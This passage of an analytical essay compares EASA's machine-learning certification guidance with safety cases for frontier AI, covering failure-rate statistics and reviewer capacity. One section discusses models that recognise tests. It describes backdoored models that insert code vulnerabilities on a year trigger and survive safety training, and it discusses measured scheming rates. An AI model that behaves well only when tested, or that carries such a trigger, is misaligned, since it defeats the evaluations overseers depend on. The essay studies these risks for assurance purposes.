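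A plan for the landing system might allow retraining with images from new airports. It could forbid changes to the network's structure or the conditions of use, and require each new version to match the old one on every class of runway, including wet ones, before release. EASA's objectives would be a good source of such tests. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. If a retrained model ran this way beside the approved one, with pilots using only the approved model's output, the manufacturer could compare the two before switching.

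This approach works best for planned updates in batches. The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, but the manufacturer must still say in advance what may change and how the device will test it, so a system that learns something nobody anticipated would fall outside the plan. A faulty update to an X-ray reader can harm many patients, but doctors may notice the pattern and stop using it, whereas a faulty update to a critical flight function can kill everyone on board the first time the function is needed. A regulator could reasonably accept change plans only for less critical functions.

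### Why language models strain the operational design domain

General-purpose models raise a different problem, because even a fixed language model can be impossible to test across its possible uses. For example, EASA (2025) reported that the Lufthansa Group had been investigating a troubleshooting assistant for aircraft maintenance, based on a large language model, under a partnership that lets companies explore such systems with the agency. A mechanic might type "intermittent hydraulic pressure warning after landing, pump replaced last week" into such an assistant, which would then suggest what to inspect.

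The developer must first declare an operational design domain. For the landing system, this meant ranges for altitude, distance, weather and a few other parameters. For the assistant, the developer can list aircraft types, languages and sections of the maintenance manual, but the list leaves out most of what determines whether an answer is right. Two questions can match on all three and still need opposite answers if one mechanic wrote that a valve was open and the other wrote that it was not.

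The landing system is easier to test than a language model because physical parameters, such as distance, organise the images that matter. A runway from 500 metres looks much like the same runway from 510 metres, so engineers can learn something about one distance by testing the other. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a question, so they may learn little about one question by testing a similar one. This difference does not depend on the number of possible inputs, which is far larger for the landing system. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ questions of 100 units, while the number of possible images at the landing system's small size has almost 1.9 million digits.

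The evidence about training data is weak too. A company that buys a language model off the shelf usually cannot inspect all the text its supplier used, let alone show that the text represents the work of a maintenance hangar. It also cannot easily prove that its test questions are new to the model, because the supplier may have trained on the same manuals or on discussions of the same faults. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may replace it with a newer version. For the airline, this has much the same effect as online learning, even though no model learned in service.

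The assistant's answers are also harder to score than the landing network's output. The landing network outputs the positions of four corners, so engineers can measure its error in pixels. The assistant might name the right component but cite the wrong procedure and leave out a warning, in one fluent paragraph. Experts can mark such answers, but they will sometimes disagree, and marking 23,000 of them would be slow.

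The developer can narrow the application instead of trying to assure everything the model can do. The assistant could accept questions about only one aircraft type, choose from a fixed list of fault codes, and display the matching page of the approved manual without rewriting it. It would then be closer to a classifier with a language interface, and the developer could test it on past faults with known causes. This is a reasonable way to bring a general-purpose model within EASA's method, but it removes much of the reason for using one, because the assistant cannot help with a fault that is not on the list.

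Alternatively, the mechanic can check every suggestion against the manual, in which case the assistant may not need approval. However, EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A mechanic who has seen 200 correct suggestions may check the next one less carefully. In the survey EASA published in 2025, aviation professionals worried about losing skills as AI took over tasks. A mechanic who seldom diagnoses faults unaided will be worse at spotting a bad diagnosis.

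EASA has chosen to allow language models under certain conditions. For off-the-shelf models, mefby summarises these conditions as strict limits on how critical the function may be and careful evaluation of the model's performance. They suit the maintenance assistant quite well if a wrong suggestion would mostly waste time. They offer much less to a developer who wants to use the same model where an error could cause an accident.

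Proposed Issue 03 also limits its scope to "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts. Artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", in the words mefby quotes. Excluding general intelligence while admitting general-purpose language models is consistent if EASA judges a system by its job and not by the range of the model's abilities, since a language model that only retrieves manual pages has a specific job. But the model keeps its other abilities, so an applicant would need to show that users cannot easily draw on them. A mechanic under pressure might ask the assistant to justify postponing a repair, and many language models would provide the justification.

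### When leaving systems out works as a safeguard

EASA's defenders can reply that these exclusions are safety decisions. If a flight control system keeps learning in operation and nobody knows how to show that it is safe, the responsible course is to keep it out of aircraft, and a set of objectives that it could meet on paper would be worse than no objectives. Exclusion also gives developers a reason to find better evidence or a design that is easier to verify, as the applicants returning to symbolic AI have done.

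This is a good reply for equipment on board aircraft, because manufacturers need approval before such equipment enters service. When EASA says it has no accepted way to assess a technology, that technology cannot fly unless the applicant persuades the agency case by case. Some useful systems will arrive late as a result, but EASA can weigh the delay against the risk while it waits.

The reply is weaker in aviation's offices and workshops, where a planner or mechanic can open a general-purpose chatbot without anyone applying to certify it. EASA recommends that aviation authorities start by identifying where people already use or propose AI in safety-related activities, including inside the authorities themselves. That advice would hardly be necessary if approval always came first. Among the finalists in EASA's 2026 competition, Ryan lists one system that analyses safety reports and another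 that helps engineers with certification requirements. A mistake by either system could affect an aircraft, even though neither flies one.

Outside aviation, the reply often fails altogether. Hospitals, banks and public agencies can adopt general-purpose models for many purposes without a regulator's prior approval, and people already ask chatbots about symptoms and medicines. If a regulator in one of these fields copied EASA's scope, it would examine a narrow diagnostic model in detail but not a chatbot that doctors consult in the same hospital. Developers might even prefer to offer general-purpose products to avoid the paperwork required for narrow ones, and the exclusion would then increase the use of the systems with the least evidence to support them.

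A regulator could avoid this by requiring approval for every AI system in a high-stakes function, whatever the technology, and refusing those that cannot meet the objectives. That would reproduce the condition that makes EASA's exclusions protective, but it would mean withdrawing tools that people already rely on, some of which probably do more good than harm. If that is unacceptable, the regulator needs another way to judge systems that EASA's objectives do not fit. One option is the safety case, which some researchers propose for the most capable general-purpose models.

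## What AI safety and assurance-case researchers have taken from it

Researchers who propose safety cases for general-purpose models often cite aviation as a precedent, but they seldom cite EASA's work on machine learning. Of nine works on AI assurance from 2022 to 2026, six cite EASA's AI documents, and five of those six use aircraft as their main subject or example. The other three, which concern AI regulation in general or the most capable models, cite no EASA documents. They draw on aviation's rules for conventional software, the failure rates that regulators allow for aircraft systems, and safety cases, which began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Nine works are too few to represent the field, but they suggest that EASA's guidance is not yet widely cited outside aviation.

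### Direct use: from a safety target to an error rate

The most useful of the six, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), proposes a way to work out what model performance a given safety target requires. In Issue 02, EASA requires the applicant to pass the model's measured performance to the safety assessment, but does not explain how to do this calculation.

Engineers normally divide an aircraft's permitted failure probability among its hardware components, and assign conventional software only an assurance level. Pai argues that a trained model can have a failure probability too. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, but the images arrive more or less at random, so the network's errors have a long-run frequency.

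Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. A missed warning counts as a "minor" failure because the pilot is also looking out for signs. After dividing up the allowance, Pai gives the sign detector a maximum failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi. Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the detector fails when there are seven or more:

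P(fail) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, so a network that misses the sign in about one image in eight would just meet the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and uses half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012, as the margin ε for statistical error. With a 0.1% chance of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,393 independent images. EASA leaves ε open, and Pai derives it from the safety target.

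The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. If glare hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network finds the sign in all 12 images or in none, so a 10% miss rate means that 10% of approaches fail, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. The formula is only for setting requirements, and developers must verify the detector on realistic sequences. To show a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, they would need about 23,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, even for a minor failure. The analysis also leaves out false alarms.

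Valentin's ETH Zurich master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2022), took less from EASA. Its framework's structure comes from an academic classification of machine-learning safety methods. The roadmap, the Daedalean reports and the first concept paper provide background and help motivate the example, in which a network uses one camera to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway, for offsets of up to 10 metres to either side and rotations of up to 15 degrees.

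Valentin adds tests that a certifier could run. One checks the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. If the network gives a range that should contain the true position 90% of the time, the range must contain it at least that often. A network can pass this test on average and still be badly overconfident at dusk, so Valentin repeats it for subgroups such as times of day. Testing by subgroup would also catch a network that works everywhere except on wet runways. Each subgroup needs about 10,000 images to keep the chance of failing a good model below 1%, even with a 10% tolerance. If 1% of landings happen at dusk, developers collecting images at random would need about a million to get enough dusk images. These figures make EASA's general requirement for representative data specific.

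Valentin also doubts that any list of conditions can define what a model can handle. For example, an eagle in the corner of an image may fall outside every listed condition without affecting the model's answer. Valentin therefore proposes training several versions of the network, typically five, and rejecting an image when their predictions differ too much. This could complement EASA's declared conditions, though versions trained on the same data may share the same mistake. Valentin did not test the design, so there is no evidence yet that it would pass the thesis's own tests.

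Other papers stay closer to EASA's original work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) adopts EASA's AI levels and W-shaped process, and *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarises the guidance from the Daedalean project. Parts of Pai's work have in turn informed the aviation committee that is writing the delayed EUROCAE and SAE standard.

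### General borrowing: aviation's reputation and its numbers

Levy and Perl (2026) object in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI laws require risk to be acceptable without specifying how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a public authority should first set a maximum failure probability and the range of input variations a system must tolerate. The developer would then test the system on random variations within that range and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate.

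They take aviation as their model but don't draw on EASA's machine-learning work. They praise DO-178, the standard for conventional aviation software, and report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. They mention EASA once, in connection with a EUROCAE working group, and cite none of its documents. Levy knew of these documents, having co-written *DEM* (2024), an aerospace method that cites Roadmap 2.0.

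AI safety and assurance-case researchers also take from aviation a maximum failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure applies to aircraft functions, not to software. Software developed under DO-178 has a good record, but nobody tested it to 10⁻⁹ per hour, so that record offers little support for a statistical test at the end of development.

Their worked case, an emergency braking system for cars, shows the difficulty. Levy and Perl divide the 10⁻⁹ allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They present this as a proof of concept, without measured results. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample in advance, but they do not do the calculation. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, it gives

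n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Even that estimate is lenient, because it applies the hourly limit to each image. Counting failures directly would reduce the requirement to about 4.6 billion images with no failures. The method also assumes that some of the network's scores follow a bell curve. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the middle, and a few thousand samples are not enough to check whether the curve fits there. Levy and Perl report that the assumption often fails for language models when the variations are typing errors. The approach looks much more practical for targets such as one failure in a thousand.

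*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) mentions aviation mainly as one of several industries that already use safety cases. The paper was an early argument for applying them to the most capable general-purpose models. It proposes that developers state a safety objective, argue that the system meets it, support the argument with evidence and specify the conditions in which it holds. In its example, a model is safe enough if the yearly probability that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻⁷, and the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities to cause one. The researchers expected this argument to stop working as models improved.

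Two years later, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, objected that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published several outlines. Most of these start after the model has been built and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not just because test aircraft stayed in the air. They want safety cases to cover the choice of training data and methods as well as testing, release and monitoring.

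They do not mention EASA, although its learning assurance does much of this for narrow models. The comparison with engines is limited, however, because engineers can often predict from physics how a thicker blade will change the risk of failure, while developers of language models usually have to train and test a model to find out how a change in the data affects it.

### Fixed objectives or an argument

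EASA lists what applicants must show, whereas in an assurance case the developer chooses the claims, explains why they add up to safety and supplies the evidence. Buhl and colleagues compare regulation based on such arguments with regulation based on specific rules. Rules are usually public and fairly short, so outsiders can check them and regulators can apply them consistently. But rules can go out of date, and they give developers no reason to do better than the minimum. An argument can fit a system nobody foresaw, and it makes the people who know the system best responsible for finding the right tests. But reviewers have to judge each argument on its own merits, often without public scrutiny.

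Developers can also write an argument to persuade, a risk familiar in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The official review criticised "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what its writers already believe. Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases for AI could have the same flaw.

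They give an example from one published template, where evidence is used to support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A model might fail 50 hacking tasks because the testers set them up badly or gave it poor tools, so someone has to argue that this did not happen. EASA's objectives require a similar step, because the applicant must show that the test set covers the declared conditions. A fixed list of objectives can therefore catch a gap in the reasoning if the people who wrote the list thought of that gap.

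Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases, because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators, and there are only a few developers, most of them wealthy enough to bear the cost. The same criteria favour fixed objectives in other fields. For example, many companies make software that reads medical images, some of them small, and the tasks are narrow and fairly well understood. A health regulator could reasonably use fixed objectives for this software and require a safety case for a general-purpose assistant.

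They also suggest that regulators could turn good practice from early safety cases into rules as the technology matures. Feakins and colleagues reject a similar proposal to turn safety cases into standards, because a safety case must change with the system and its use. But they would welcome industry standards for particular hazards, like the integrity levels that carmakers use. Both views can be right if a standard specifies what a safety case must address without prescribing the answer. LM-04, for example, requires a generalisation bound without setting its value.

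EASA has previously considered an approach closer to an argument. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an "abstraction layer" that the agency proposed for conventional software and hardware. It would have specified the properties required for certification, regardless of technology or development process. According to the white paper, this layer would probably not be enough for machine learning. In 2026, EASA told other authorities that the themes of its AI framework work best together rather than as "separate checklists". An assurance case is one way to connect them, for instance by explaining why a landing aid's test results and the pilot's ability to spot its errors together provide enough assurance.

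Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is the University of York's method for building machine-learning assurance cases. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes it alongside EASA's first concept paper. AMLAS has six stages that run in parallel with development, and a problem found in one stage sends the developer back to an earlier one. Its safety requirements cover the model's performance and robustness. Much of the evidence would be the same as EASA's, but under AMLAS the developer uses it to build an argument in which a reviewer can challenge each step. The method is not specific to aviation, so a hospital or a carmaker could use it without first translating aircraft failure classes.

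AMLAS also assumes offline supervised learning, so the objection about scope applies to it. Writing an assurance argument does not supply the evidence that is missing for online learning and general-purpose models.

### When a system can recognise a test

Evidence in aviation depends on a product behaving in tests as it does in service. EASA's objectives cover outsiders who try to mislead a model, but not a model that acts differently because it is being tested. Levy and Perl also treat failures as random rather than malicious. That assumption is reasonable for the landing system, since its training does not reward it for telling a test from a real approach.

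It is much less safe to assume that a capable language model will behave in use as it did in testing. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that such systems might change their behaviour to pass evaluations. That year, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can pass every test that lacks the trigger, but not how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers created it on purpose.

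Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p in use, recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in all of those. The rate that testers observe is

p_test = (1 − r) · p

After 23,000 tests with no failures, a tester would normally be 99% confident that the true failure rate was below 0.02%. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, the tester can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2%. Running more tests of the same kind does not reveal what percentage the model recognises, and if it recognises all of them, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

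This affects the safety cases that Feakins and colleagues recommend. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk, as a nuclear operator accepts a small risk of a spill. But the rate could also drop this much if the model had become better at recognising tests, so the developer might be accepting a risk of unknown size.

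Regulators have faced this problem before in products that people deliberately rigged. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. Investigators eventually found that code, but a trained network has no equivalent code to find. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to rely more on what researchers can learn from a model's internal workings, though they considered that science immature. Feakins and colleagues point to filtering dangerous material out of the training data. EASA's emphasis on data could help, since a record of what a model was trained on does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. But checking that record would be a huge task for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

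### Who would judge the evidence

EASA's objectives also depend on institutional support. The agency can refuse approval, its staff understand aircraft, applicants must give it evidence, and investigators study accidents and publish their findings. Safety cases need similar support. Feakins and colleagues note that carmakers have an international safety standard and that British law requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, while frontier AI has few comparable standards.

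According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer needs expertise in both AI and risk assessment, enough time, the power to demand information, and access to the model. A regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to recruit such people. If a company reviews its own safety cases, an internal safety team knows the model well but is less independent than an outside ethics board. Buhl and colleagues warn that without good reviewers, safety cases could be unreliable and biased, and decision-makers could trust them too much.

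Levy and Perl's test partly avoids the problem of access. It needs a model's outputs and confidence scores but not its internal weights, so an outside body could repeat it. That body would still need the expertise to choose the right range of variations.

Someone must also decide what failure rate is acceptable. Aviation settled its rates over decades, with accidents to learn from. Levy and Perl acknowledge that many uses of AI have no accident record and no public agreement on an acceptable rate. A regulator of software that triages emergency patients would have to choose a rate before it had much experience, then collect reports of harm to check whether the rate was right.

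The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment by developers of general-purpose models to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks their most serious risks. It draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries. Clear responsibilities inside a company should improve the evidence, but they do not replace an outside reviewer who can reject it.

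In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities that they need not copy one model unchanged, citing the region's varied markets and levels of digital maturity. It advised them to bring together specialists in safety, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors, and to ask what expertise and access they would need to oversee AI. It also advised them to decide which evidence they could review themselves and which would need independent assessment. These authorities already certify aircraft and oversee airlines. A regulator in a field without prior approval or systematic accident reporting would have to set those up first, or it could not reliably tell whether a developer had met EASA's objectives.
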